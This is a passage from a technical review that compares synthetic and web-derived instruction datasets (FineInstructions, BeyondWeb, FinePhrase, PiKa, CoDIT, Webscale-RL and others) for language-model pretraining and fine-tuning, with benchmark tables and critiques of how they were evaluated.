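FineInstructions came first in every column. On the smaller corpus, its filtered pairs scored 31.7 on MixEval, 78 percent above the 17.8 for web pages. The paper's text gives this gain as about 69 percent, but that figure matches the unfiltered pairs' score of 30.1.

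Instruction Pre-Training was an early attempt to put instruction pairs into pretraining at scale. It beat ordinary pages in this comparison too, but only by 2 points on MixEval. Its training data paired each page with questions about it, so the models had less practice at answering questions without an accompanying page.

The MixEval results by subject make it less clear that FineInstructions teaches more facts. MixEval takes its 4,000 questions from older tests, and a third of them come from TriviaQA, which asks for short factual answers without offering options. After 300 billion tokens, the FineInstructions student scored 20.9 on these questions, the student trained on web pages 20.4, and the student trained on Nemotron-CC's question-answer pairs 23.0. But FineInstructions had a clear lead over web pages on the smaller corpus, scoring 13.2 against 3.2.

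At 300 billion tokens, nearly two thirds of its total lead over web pages came from DROP and MMLU. On DROP, where the answer depends on a passage that the student can read, it scored 38.0, compared with 13.6 for the web student. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, it scored 45.2, compared with 28.0. Guessing among MMLU's four options would give 25 percent, so the web student did little better than chance. These scores don't show whether it lacked the knowledge or couldn't use it to choose between options.

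Patel and colleagues repeated the Nemotron-CC comparison with smaller and larger students.

| Student | Training data | MixEval | MT-Bench-101 | Wins for FineInstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million parameters | Web pages | 18.5 | 2.8 | 65.1% |
| | FineInstructions | 31.9 | 3.2 | |
| 1.8 billion parameters | Web pages | 24.0 | 3.5 | 63.6% |
| | FineInstructions | 33.0 | 3.9 | |
| 7 billion parameters | Web pages | 33.0 | 4.4 | 59.0% |
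| | FineInstructions | 42.6 | 4.3 | |

The MixEval lead was still nearly 10 points at the largest size. But the advantage on open-ended requests shrank as the students grew, and on MT-Bench-101 it was gone by 7 billion parameters. In a direct comparison on AlpacaEval, the 1.8-billion-parameter FineInstructions student tied with the 7-billion-parameter web student.

### Objections to the comparison

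The tests ask questions, which may have favored the models that had trained on questions. Patel and colleagues argue that the other synthetic datasets also consist of requests and answers made from documents, so any advantage over those must come from the more realistic prompts, the copied answers and the filtering. They also read the responses and found that all the models could answer in a reasonable form, with few breakdowns.

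The reply works fairly well for the synthetic datasets, although many of their questions rely on a preceding document. It doesn't address the comparison with ordinary pages. Developers normally tune a web-trained model on instructions before giving it to users, and the InstructGPT results showed that a few thousand examples can change its behaviour a great deal. The experiment tests the students straight after pretraining, so a fairer comparison would give both the same instruction tuning first and see how much of the gap remained.

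Another objection is that the judges are language models, which might share preferences with the model that filtered the training pairs. GPT-5 mini graded MixEval and MT-Bench-101, and GPT-4-Turbo chose the winners on AlpacaEval. Grading MixEval was easier because the judge had a reference answer. AlpacaEval corrects for judges' preference for long answers, but it can't correct for every shared preference.

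Patel and colleagues defend the choice on practical grounds. The usual alternative is to compare the probabilities a student assigns to the possible answers. A student trained on FineInstructions almost always gives long answers, so it assigns a low probability to a bare option even when it can answer the question correctly. They also cite studies that found such scoring unreliable. The difference in format makes their results hard to compare with those of Niklaus and colleagues, who used probability-based scoring.

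They don't report perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts text, and concede that ordinary pretraining would probably do better on it. They argue that the goal is useful answers, and that predicting web pages is only an indirect way to get them. That is reasonable for a chatbot, but developers also use perplexity to check whether a model has learned from a broad range of text. A student trained only on answers to questions could have gaps that three question-based tests miss.

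Liang's experiments with Generative Curation measured text prediction, but they can't fill this gap because the method cleans and selects pages without writing prompts and responses. The choice of filter affected the results, and a weak web baseline makes any rewriting look better, so a synthetic dataset should be compared with the best available selection of real pages.

### Longer training in BeyondWeb

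*BeyondWeb* reports the longest training runs. DatologyAI trained a 1-billion-parameter student on a trillion tokens, nearly 50 times as many as in the FinePhrase experiments, and students with 3 and 8 billion parameters on 180 billion tokens. The synthetic mixtures were 40 percent synthetic text and 60 percent text from RedPajama, a lightly filtered web corpus. The scores are average accuracies on 14 tests.

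| Training data | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama only | 50.7% | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| Question-answer rewrites | 52.5% | 55.3% | 58.4% |
| Cosmopedia | 52.2% | 55.8% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-CC's best synthetic text | 54.3% | 58.8% | 61.1% |
| BeyondWeb | 57.4% | 60.8% | 63.7% |

The 8-billion-parameter student trained on 23.2 billion tokens of the BeyondWeb mixture matched the one trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama. *BeyondWeb* credits the variety of the rewrites, which include question-answer pairs, texts in a more instructive tone, and pages reorganised to contain more information per token. The students trained on a single style improved early and then levelled off relative to RedPajama. In the trillion-token run, the other synthetic mixtures lost ground, while BeyondWeb's lead kept growing.

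The paper describes DatologyAI's curation platform as the company's product, so the company has a reason to present a large advantage. Niklaus and colleagues note that DatologyAI didn't release the data, so outsiders can't repeat the main comparison.

The datasets in this comparison also differ in more than the rewriting method. BeyondWeb's source pages were a high-quality part of DCLM that the company selected with its own methods, while the question-answer rewrites came from ordinary RedPajama pages. Cosmopedia has only about 27 billion tokens, so the trillion-token run must have repeated it about 15 times. The model trained on it may have levelled off as much because of this repetition as because of the uniform textbook style.

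The smaller experiments in *BeyondWeb* are better controlled. Each trained a student with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. One tested what to do when there are only 10 billion tokens of good text.

| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens, read twice | 45.5% |
| 10 billion tokens, plus continuations written by a model | 46.2% |
| 20 billion tokens of real text | 46.2% |
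| BeyondWeb mixture | 50.4% |

*BeyondWeb* concludes that well-designed synthetic data can break through the "data wall", the point at which good web text runs short. But the generators were trained on far more than 20 billion tokens, so they could add facts missing from the student's pages. The paper acknowledges this problem for the continuations, but it also applies to the BeyondWeb mixture. The experiment by Roberts and colleagues is a stronger test of what rewriting alone can do, because its generator was trained on only the student's own 5 billion tokens.

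The two groups' results on simple rewrites agree. *BeyondWeb* used summary and continuation prompts as baselines for its own mixture, and found that they improved on repeated web text by only 1.2 and 0.7 points. Niklaus and colleagues tested the same prompts in the FinePhrase experiments and report that both improved on the source pages but neither matched DCLM.

### Whether a larger generator helps

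The studies disagree more seriously about how large the generator should be, which matters because generators account for most of the cost of making the data. Niklaus and colleagues used five sizes of Gemma 3 to write mathematical word problems, then trained student models of four sizes on them.

| Student | 270M generator | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million parameters | 10.96 | 12.14 | 11.50 | 11.49 | 11.50 |
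| 1.2 billion parameters | 13.80 | 15.31 | 15.06 | 14.68 | 14.76 |
| 2.9 billion parameters | 13.80 | 15.97 | 14.75 | 16.40 | 15.72 |
| 6.2 billion parameters | 14.39 | 16.85 | 16.69 | 17.06 | 16.69 |

The smallest generator was clearly too weak, but Niklaus and colleagues conclude that going beyond 1 billion parameters brings no further benefit. *BeyondWeb* found that with Llama models, gains slowed above 3 billion parameters. Its student models averaged 47.3 percent with a 1-billion-parameter generator, 48.8 percent with 3 billion and 49.2 percent with 8 billion.

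The scores on individual tests explain much of the difference. These are for the 1.2-billion-parameter student:

| Test | 270M generator | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (questions about a passage) | 44.42 | 53.81 | 46.03 | 43.39 | 42.08 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 10.60 | 12.36 | 13.51 | 13.96 | 14.30 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 2.90 | 3.12 | 3.32 | 3.83 | 4.25 |

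Arithmetic and pronoun scores rose with every increase in generator size, while the SQuAD v2 score peaked at 1 billion parameters and then fell. The 27-billion-parameter generator's overall average was 0.55 points below that of the 1-billion-parameter generator. SQuAD v2 lowered its average by 0.98 points relative to the smaller generator, and the other 11 tests together raised it by 0.43. The 4-billion-parameter generator had a similar lead on those 11 tests. SQuAD v2 isn't among the 14 tests in *BeyondWeb*, which may be why that study found a modest benefit from larger generators. Both experiments suggest the benefit is small.

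These leads are also close in size to the noise in the scores. With the 4-billion-parameter generator, for example, the 2.9-billion-parameter student scored lower than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, although larger students nearly always scored higher.

The difficulty of the task also matters. One prompt, from an earlier method called REWIRE, asks the generator to plan like an expert before rewriting a page. Going from 1 to 4 billion parameters raised this prompt's score from 13.72 to 14.58, but larger generators added nothing. The REWIRE paper had argued that rewriting poor pages well requires a large model, and it used one with 70 billion parameters. On other tasks, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma scored over a point higher than the 1-billion-parameter one at continuing good pages, but about 1.5 points lower at summarising them.

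General ability was a poor guide to rewriting ability. In *BeyondWeb*, the generator with the lowest benchmark score of four, OLMo-2-7B, produced the best training text, although all four results were within a point of one another. Niklaus and colleagues found larger differences between families of small models when they averaged over their four formats:

| Generator family | Average score |
|---|---|
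| SmolLM2 | 16.55 |
| Falcon 3 | 15.54 |
| Granite 3.1 | 14.87 |
| Llama 3.2 | 14.79 |
| Gemma 3 | 14.72 |
| Qwen 3 | 14.49 |

The rewriting tasks in SmolLM2's instruction tuning probably helped. Niklaus and colleagues also credit SmolLM2's less repetitive output. Its lead was again greatest on SQuAD v2, where its students averaged 59.67 and no other family's students averaged more than 51.55.

Training a small rewriter specifically for the task can help more than making it larger. *RePro* uses reinforcement learning to train a small model to rewrite pages, rewarding rewrites that are high in quality and faithful to the source. The paper criticizes the standard approach for relying on a very large model whose rewrites often depart from the source.

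Niklaus and colleagues built FinePhrase by using the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 to rewrite FineWeb pages in the four formats they had designed. This produced 1.35 billion examples and 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s, whereas REWIRE took roughly 352,000 GPU-hours to produce 400 billion tokens. Among the four formats, tables mixed with FineWeb-HQ gave the 1.2-billion-parameter student models their best average score, 17.18.

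### Poor source pages

Niklaus and colleagues tested whether rewriting could make use of pages that quality filters discard, which would greatly increase the supply of usable text. They had the generator rewrite pages that the educational classifier had scored 0 or 1 as tutorials.

| First half of the training text | Second half | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Poor pages | Poor pages | 8.83 |
| Poor pages | Tutorials from poor pages | 9.63 |
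| Good pages | Good pages | 11.82 |
| Good pages | Tutorials from poor pages | 12.99 |
| Good pages | Tutorials from good pages | 14.30 |

Replacing half of the good pages with rewritten poor ones improved the student by 1.17 points. The improvement depended on the good pages in the other half, since poor pages and their rewrites together scored below good pages alone. Source quality hardly mattered for FAQs, which scored 14.39 when made from poor pages and 14.45 when made from good ones.

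*BeyondWeb* found a similar pattern. Adding rewritten poor pages to good web text gave 48.6 percent, compared with 45.6 percent when the poor pages were added unchanged. Adding rewrites of the good pages instead, so that the same content appeared twice, gave 49.2 percent. *BeyondWeb* takes this as evidence that quality matters more than novelty, but the gap is only 0.6 points and comes from a short run. A longer run would repeat the good pages many more times, which might make new facts from poor pages more valuable.

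### Whether synthetic data can stand alone

Patel and colleagues trained models on instruction-answer pairs alone and got better results than ordinary pretraining. Niklaus and colleagues conclude that original web text remains essential, but their results for student models trained with and without it are more mixed than that conclusion suggests.

| Format | Rewritten pages only | Half rewritten, half web |
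|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| FAQs | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Adding web text clearly helped three formats and made no measurable difference to word problems. Each format alone also scored higher than the FineWeb-HQ pages it came from (11.82), although the lead for tutorials is within the noise. A developer with only those pages would do better to train on the rewrites than on the originals, and usually better still to use both.

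Niklaus and colleagues argue that students need web text mainly for common sense, because rewriting loses some of the variety of natural language. Their evidence is that students trained on synthetic mixtures score lower than those trained on DCLM on HellaSwag, a test of how everyday scenes continue, and PIQA, a test of how to do practical tasks. The source pages account for most of this difference in scores.

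| Training text | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM | 9.25 | 7.42 |
| FineWeb, poor pages | 8.95 | 6.30 |
| FineWeb-HQ | 7.51 | 5.73 |
| FineWeb-HQ and word problems | 7.68 | 6.11 |
| Word problems only | 6.99 | 5.76 |
| Tables only | 6.05 | 5.02 |
| DCLM and tutorials from FineWeb-HQ | 8.87 | 7.28 |

Even without any rewriting, training on FineWeb-HQ gave much lower scores than training on DCLM, and adding word problems raised the FineWeb-HQ scores slightly. Pages that the educational filter rejects also gave better scores on both tests, presumably because they contain more about everyday life. Training on rewrites alone lowers the HellaSwag score further, especially when the rewrites are tables. Replacing the FineWeb-HQ half of a tutorial mixture with DCLM recovers most of the loss, so a developer can largely avoid the problem by choosing broader web text.

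The best proportion of synthetic data is also uncertain. Niklaus and colleagues varied it from 10 to 90 percent, using SmolLM2's rewrites and averaging over the four formats. The score rose from 15.1 at 10 percent to 16.8 at 60 percent, then stayed level through 90 percent (16.7). *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, based on more than 1,000 trained models, instead recommends about 30 percent. Different tests may explain part of the disagreement. Formulas that predict loss on web text favor training on more web text, while tests made of questions favor models trained on many questions.

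"Synthetic only" also means different things in different studies. The FinePhrase generators wrote nearly all of their half of the text. In FineInstructions, at least 80 percent of each answer is copied from a page that a person probably wrote, so the student still sees a lot of natural language. FineInstructions' success therefore doesn't show that a student could learn equally well from text written entirely by a model.

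### Limits of small students and short runs

The 1.2-billion-parameter students in the FinePhrase experiments had nearly 18 training tokens per parameter, close to the usual 20, but the 6.2-billion-parameter students had fewer than four. When trained only on FineWeb-HQ, the 6.2-billion-parameter students averaged 13.38, lower than the 14.30 averaged by 500-million-parameter students that were also trained on tables. The results show that synthetic text speeds up early learning in larger models, but a fully trained model might catch up from web pages alone, because it would have time to learn the same information in its original, less convenient form.

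Longer training could also change which method is best. Repeated exposure to a few formats is unlikely to do harm within 21 billion tokens, but the trillion-token run in *BeyondWeb* suggests that narrow synthetic data eventually stops helping. Even that run is short by production standards, since Liu and colleagues trained Instella-MoE on seven times as many tokens.

Small students are also poor at the tasks that developers of large models care about most. All of the 1.8-billion-parameter students in the FineInstructions experiments scored below 3 percent on GSM8K's arithmetic problems, and none scored above 3.2 percent, or one question out of 31, on the competition problems from MATH. When every student scores this low, an experiment can't show which dataset is better for teaching reasoning. A large generator's extra knowledge and more careful output might also help more when the student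 is capable enough to learn from them, and the largest student in any of these experiments had 8 billion parameters.

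## Controlled fine-tuning and reinforcement learning experiments

Pretraining a new model for every dataset is expensive, so researchers usually test instruction data on an existing base model, which has had only pretraining. A base model with 7 or 8 billion parameters, pretrained on trillions of tokens, can also solve problems that the small student models in the pretraining experiments could not. But because it has already learned a great deal, a higher score after tuning may mean that it learned something new or that it became better at using what it had learned before.

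### The first large gains from web pairs

In 2024, Yue and colleagues fine-tuned four base models on the ten million WebInstruct pairs to make the MAmmoTH2 models. The averages below cover seven tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning.

| Base model | MATH before | MATH after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 11.2% | 36.7% | 38.8% | 52.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 21.3% | 35.8% | 45.5% | 54.3% |
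| Mixtral-8×7B | 28.4% | 39.0% | 52.4% | 58.9% |
| Yi-34B | 15.9% | 35.0% | 50.7% | 56.4% |

The size of Mistral's gain depends on how its starting point is measured. In a smaller experiment in the same paper, the untuned model scored 15.7 percent on MATH and 47.4 percent on GSM8K, compared with 11.2 and 36.2 percent in the main results. The main results use other groups' published scores where they exist, which may explain the difference. With the higher starting points, the gain is 21 points on both tests, which is still large for a dataset that wasn't built from either test's training problems.

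Yue and colleagues also tuned Mistral-7B on between one and ten million pairs. Accuracy on MATH, school science questions and problems that require a named theorem kept improving as they added pairs. Tuning on mathematics pairs alone gave the best MATH score but barely changed the score on MMLU's science questions. The best GSM8K score came from pairs on subjects other than mathematics and science.

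Meta's own tuned model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, averaged 53.4 percent on the same seven tests. Tuning the same base model on WebInstruct alone gave 54.3 percent. Further tuning on public instruction sets, some derived from the training problems of MATH and GSM8K, added 4.8 points and produced MAmmoTH2-8B-Plus, which scored 59.1 percent. Yue and colleagues emphasize that the model reached this score without human annotation.

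### Whether gains continue as web text is added

A newer dataset beat WebInstruct at equal size. In *MANTA*, Yeen, Hong and colleagues (2025) condensed each web page into a short syllabus, from which a 32-billion-parameter model wrote questions and answers. They tuned three base models on a million of these pairs and, for comparison, on a million from each of WebInstruct, Magpie-Pro (which Llama-3-70B wrote from memory) and Orca 3 (which GPT-4 made from raw text). The scores are averages over eight tests.

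| Tuning set (1 million pairs) | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | EXAONE-3.5-7.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebInstruct sample | 28.7 | 37.3 | 39.6 |
| Magpie-Pro | 28.6 | 44.4 | 47.1 |
| Orca 3 | 43.0 | 48.8 | 49.1 |
| MANTA | 47.9 | 53.2 | 57.6 |

Two of these averages, for Magpie-Pro with Mistral and WebInstruct with EXAONE, are recalculated from the individual test scores because the averages printed in the paper are about seven points too low. MANTA ranks first with either set of values. However, some of the other datasets' low scores are probably due to how the models formatted their answers. Mistral tuned on Magpie-Pro scored 10.2 percent on MMLU, far worse than guessing, so it must often have answered in a format that the scoring program couldn't read.

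Tripling the MANTA data to three million pairs raised the EXAONE model's average score by only 0.8 points. Its score on MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems, rose from 54.0 to 57.4 percent. Its MMLU score stayed level, and its GPQA-Diamond score fell by 4.5 points, or nine questions.

The benefit of more data is clearer in *From Real to Synthetic*, which tuned Llama-3-8B on increasingly large subsets of its SynthQuestions dataset. It tested each model on AlpacaEval 2.0, which gives the percentage of 805 requests where a judge model prefers the tuned model's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's. The score rose from about 16 percent with 100,000 pairs to about 19 percent with a million. The GSM8K score rose from 58.3 to 70.5 percent. The experiment did not go beyond a million pairs.

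The SynthQuestions experiments also tested what the web pages contributed. Llama-3-70B wrote 100,000 prompts from example questions alone, without any page or imagined reader. Student models trained on these scored about 11 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0 and at most 45.3 percent on GSM8K, well below the results for 100,000 SynthQuestions pairs, even though a much smaller model had written the SynthQuestions prompts. Filtering may explain part of the gap, since the SynthQuestions prompts had passed a screen for clarity and difficulty. Removing the added mathematics and code documents from the SynthQuestions sources hardly changed the AlpacaEval score but lowered the GSM8K score to 50.3 percent.

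Yuan and colleagues compared datasets at several sizes by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on questions with written-out solutions. Llama-3.3-70B wrote the solutions in their own dataset, NaturalReasoning, so training on it was distillation. The table shows the average score across MATH, GPQA and MMLU-Pro.

| Tuning set | 500,000 questions | 1.5 million | 2.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebInstruct | 22.7% | 24.1% | 26.0% |
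| OpenMathInstruct-2 | 36.2% | 39.3% | 39.2% |
| NaturalReasoning | 38.4% | 43.2% | 44.1% |

Training the base model on 1.5 million NaturalReasoning questions raised its score above that of Meta's own Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Nearly doubling the data then added less than a point. OpenMathInstruct-2, which contains only mathematics, produced the best MATH score at every size but a much lower MMLU-Pro score than NaturalReasoning.

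WebInstruct did much worse here than in its developers' tests. With 2.8 million pairs, the student scored 14.5 percent on MATH, while Yue and colleagues report 35.8 percent for a similar Llama model. Yue and colleagues used all ten million pairs and placed four worked examples before each test question, whereas Yuan and colleagues gave no examples. A student that has learned to give bare answers may need such examples to write out its reasoning. The same dataset can therefore look strong or weak depending on the test procedure, so scores from different papers are a poor guide to which data is better.

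Training on more pairs sometimes lowered scores. Training on WebInstruct gave a GPQA score of 29.0 percent with 500,000 pairs and 26.1 percent with 2.8 million. This fits the warning in *Not All Documents Are What You Need for Extracting Instruction Tuning Data* against using every extracted pair, though both scores are close to the 25 percent expected from guessing.

### The case for a small, demanding set

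Zhou, Liu and colleagues argued in *LIMA* (2023) that a few good examples might be enough to make a base model usable if it already has most of the knowledge it needs. They tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. People rated its answers as good as GPT-4's or better 43 percent of the time.

More recently, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025) argue in *PiKa* that large collections of easy requests teach a model little beyond surface patterns, while hard requests make it draw on deeper knowledge. To support this, they built a set of 30,000 synthetic pairs. They had GPT-4o write demanding requests as experts in fields such as medicine and engineering, then answer each request several times. A reward model scored the answers, and they kept the best one for each request.

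One experiment compared Llama-3-8B models tuned on PiKa with models tuned on much larger public datasets. It evaluated them on AlpacaEval, with scores corrected for answer length, and on Arena-Hard, which uses 500 difficult requests from real users.

| Tuning set | Pairs | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 1 million | 12.4% | 7.7% | 65.7% | 67.0% |
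| WildChat | 652,000 | 14.8% | 11.7% | 66.0% | 48.8% |
| Magpie-Pro | 300,000 | 24.1% | 23.9% | 64.3% | 47.9% |
| PiKa | 30,000 | 32.8% | 33.5% | 62.9% | 52.8% |
| Meta's own (Llama-3-8B-Instruct) | over 10 million | 28.4% | 24.5% | 67.8% | 71.7% |

On both chat tests, the model trained on PiKa beat Meta's own tuned model and a model trained on a set ten times PiKa's size. Training on just 10,000 PiKa pairs gave a score of 31.0 percent on AlpacaEval. Tripling the data added 1.8 points, while scores from three random samples of 10,000 differed by up to 0.9. Yin and colleagues also used the same reward model to select the top 30,000 pairs from Magpie-Pro, a larger set, but the student trained on them scored only 20.9 percent.

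GPT-4o both generated the PiKa data and judged the main tests, so the results may be biased toward its style. Two other judges, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1-mini, also ranked PiKa above Magpie-Pro and Meta's model after the length correction, but they come from the same company as GPT-4o and could share some of its biases.

The fixed-answer tests are a bigger problem for the general claim that small sets are enough. PiKa had the lowest MMLU score of the ten models, and its GSM8K score was 14 points below that of OpenHermes 2.5. Yin and colleagues attribute the weakness in mathematics to the near-absence of mathematical examples. Adding a few thousand might fix it, but the experiment doesn't test that. It also includes no large set made from web pages, so PiKa's wins were over chat logs and pairs that models generated mostly without source text.

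### What tuning seems to teach

The argument for small sets assumes that tuning mainly changes how a model answers and adds little to what it knows. Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, tried to make training responses that carry only the first kind of lesson. Their method, CoDIT, uses two versions of the same teacher, one with pretraining only and one after tuning. It gives each possible next token v the score

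s(v) = log P_tuned(v) − log P_pretrained(v),

where both probabilities depend on the prompt and the response so far. The highest-scoring token comes next.

Suppose someone asks whether to dig up potatoes whose leaves have just turned yellow. For the first word of the answer, the tuned model gives "The" a probability of 50 percent and "Not" 40 percent, while the pretrained model gives them 50 and 5 percent. CoDIT scores each word by the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. "The" scores 0 and "Not" scores log 8, or about 2.1, so CoDIT begins with "Not" and answers the question directly. To prevent absurd choices, it considers only tokens whose probability under the tuned model is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's.

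Ichinose and colleagues applied this to about 250,000 prompts from chat logs, using three teachers and three students. The table shows averages over the nine teacher-student pairs. WildBench and MT-Bench also use a model to score answers to open-ended requests.

| Training responses | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-corrected | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's ordinary response | 45.3 | 56.2% | 42.1% | 73.7 |
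| Best of five responses | 46.6 | 57.3% | 43.1% | 73.3 |
| CoDIT | 48.9 | 61.3% | 45.5% | 74.5 |

Students trained on CoDIT responses beat those trained on ordinary responses for all nine pairs on WildBench and on the uncorrected AlpacaEval score. They won for eight pairs on the length-corrected AlpacaEval score, but only five on MT-Bench. A separate judge rated the two kinds of responses about equally good, so the students apparently learned more from the CoDIT responses despite their similar quality. Ichinose and colleagues conclude that the teacher's pretrained knowledge acts as noise in the training data.

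That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports, because the tests measure how well a student handles requests. None isolates factual knowledge, so a student could improve on them while learning fewer facts. CoDIT also doesn't remove every fact from a response. If the tuned teacher is 95 percent sure that the next word after "two" is "weeks", the plausibility rule will usually exclude every alternative, and the fact stays in the response. The results do support the narrower idea that how a response is written matters a great deal in tuning. Gains on MMLU from web-derived pairs are compatible with this idea, since better use of existing knowledge can also raise that score.

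CoDIT also outperformed pairs made from web pages. Llama-3.1-8B scored 37.2 on WildBench when trained on WebR-Pro, the stronger of two sets made by reworking web pages. It scored 48.3 when trained on ordinary responses from Gemma 3 27B to the chat-log prompts, and CoDIT raised this to 54.1. About two thirds of the 17-point difference therefore came from different prompts, a different teacher and more pairs.

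### Reinforcement learning from web questions

Reinforcement learning avoids copying a teacher's responses. Cen and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B write 16 answers to each question from Webscale-RL and used a judge model to check them against the reference answer. Their training algorithm, GRPO, compares the answers to the same question with one another. An answer with reward R gets the weight

A = (R − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

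If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Training then makes the correct answers more likely, with a weight of about 1.7, and the wrong ones less likely, with a weight of about −0.6. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, the rewards don't differ and the student learns nothing from the question. A question is therefore useful only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the student being trained.

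The researchers trained a model on 150,000 of the dataset's 1.2 million questions. For comparison, they continued pretraining another copy of the same model on a million documents, including those used to make the questions. They also gave both copies ordinary fine-tuning on the same 10,000 worked examples, so that the first would not do better just because it had practiced answering.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | MATH-500 | Average of seven tests |
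|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 37.8% | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| Continued pretraining | 39.9% | 44.0% | 48.3% |
| Best cleaned version of the documents | 39.9% | 44.4% | 48.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on Webscale-RL | 43.7% | 58.0% | 52.1% |

MATH-500 accounts for more than half of the 3.8-point lead over continued pretraining. Scores on the programming tests were nearly the same. About 150,000 of the 1.2 million questions came from existing collections of reasoning problems, so not all of the mathematical training data came from ordinary web pages.

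Cen and colleagues report that on MMLU-Pro, reinforcement learning with about 10 million tokens matched continued pretraining with 1 billion. But they count the tokens in the source documents, which the student model isn't given during reinforcement learning. The count excludes the answers the model generates and trains on.

By a rough estimate, the hundredfold saving shrinks to about sixfold when the student's generated answers are counted. The full run of 150,000 questions seems to correspond to 100 million source tokens, since the reported gains are almost identical. Ten million source tokens would then yield 15,000 questions and 240,000 answers. If an answer averages 500 tokens, the student generates 120 million tokens. Each takes about two operations per parameter to generate and six to train on, compared with six for each pretraining token. At the maximum answer length of 2,560 tokens,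 the saving almost disappears.

The judge model requires extra computation, and Cen and colleagues acknowledge that it is a bottleneck. Using GPT-4.1 to filter the documents and write the questions adds more. Counting source tokens still makes sense for a developer who is short of text but has computation to spare, which is the situation that forecasts of a data shortage describe.

The experiment also changes the data and the training method at the same time. Cen and colleagues didn't try ordinary fine-tuning on the same 150,000 pairs, or reinforcement learning on an equally large set from another source. Either comparison could show how much of the gain depends on web-derived questions. Some of the improvement might come from reinforcement learning with checkable answers, whatever the source of the questions.

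Yuan and colleagues used NaturalReasoning for self-training, in which a model learns from its own responses using feedback from a reward model. They report that a model scoring its own responses could outperform strong external reward models. For the science subset in their answer-filtering test, they selected 15,000 varied questions from NaturalReasoning that were similar to 250 GPQA questions outside the Diamond subset. The gains in that test were tiny, which may be partly because the student model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had already had extensive instruction tuning and so had less to gain than a base model.

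### Separating volume, difficulty and the teacher

In most comparisons between a large and a small dataset, the two differ in more than size. PiKa has fewer pairs than Magpie-Pro, but also harder prompts and a different teacher model. Yin and colleagues ran smaller experiments that partly separate these factors. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval scores, and each PiKa set in it has about 10,000 pairs.

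| Teacher | Easy prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 15.4% (Magpie-Pro) | 14.6% (PiKa) |
| GPT-4o | 21.9% (simplified PiKa) | 31.0% (PiKa) |

Hard prompts helped when GPT-4o answered them but showed no sign of helping when Llama-3-70B did. A judge rated the quality of Llama's responses to the hard prompts at 7.0 out of 10, compared with 9.6 for GPT-4o's. Hard prompts therefore seem useful only when the teacher model can answer them well. The comparison is imperfect because the easy prompts in the table's first row are different requests, not simplified versions of the hard ones.

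Variety in the prompts matters separately from their difficulty. When Yin and colleagues removed the expert roles, GPT-4o wrote near-duplicate prompts. The student trained on them scored 13.8 percent, compared with 21.9 percent for the simplified PiKa prompts, even though the near-duplicates were rated slightly harder.

Yeen and colleagues held the teacher fixed in another way. They took 300,000 prompts from each of three datasets, had the same model answer all of them, and tuned the EXAONE student on the results. They repeated this with three teachers. These are average scores over MMLU's four subject groups:

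| Teacher | Magpie-Pro prompts | Orca 3 prompts | MANTA prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE-3.5 2B | 61.3% | 57.8% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 65.5% | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o | 65.8% | 61.5% | 67.3% |

MANTA's web-derived prompts gave the highest scores with every teacher, which is good evidence that the choice of prompts matters. Changing the prompts moved the score by 3 to 7 points and changing the teacher moved it by 4 to 7, so the teacher mattered about as much, although Yeen and colleagues call the choice of prompts the dominant factor. GPT-4o's responses were no better overall as training data than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's, so a teacher's general reputation may not predict how much a student learns from it.

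A cleaner experiment would start with one pool of web pages. A generator would write an easy and a hard question from each page, and a weaker and a stronger teacher would answer both. Researchers would tune the same base model on 30,000 and 300,000 pairs for each combination of difficulty and teacher, giving eight training sets. Because hard questions tend to get longer answers, researchers would need to match the number of training tokens, repeating the small sets as necessary. Tests would need to include both open-ended requests and questions with fixed answers, because PiKa did very well on the first but very poorly on the second. With three random seeds for each set, this would take 24 tuning runs. Adding prompts written without the pages, but matched for difficulty and answered by the same teachers, would show what the web text adds.

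## Inspections of finished datasets for errors and repetition

A training experiment gives a score for a whole dataset, so it can't show which pairs are wrong or how many are near copies of one another. To find out, someone has to read the pairs or analyse them with a program. This practice goes back at least to Self-Instruct, which checked a sample of GPT-3's examples by hand and found many of them faulty. Those examples had no source documents to compare them with, but in data made from web pages, a fault can come from the page, the extraction step or the model that rewrote the text.

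### Kinds of fault

The examples in this table come from samples that Yue and colleagues published from WebInstruct and Niklaus and colleagues published from their FinePhrase experiments.

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong answer | A quiz asks which of four remarks is free of biased language. The answer given is "I think I've been gypped." |
| Answer not supported by its source | A table lists seven famous clients of an architect. The answer that is supposed to come from the table names eight. |
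| Question that needs its document | "How do these devices work?" |
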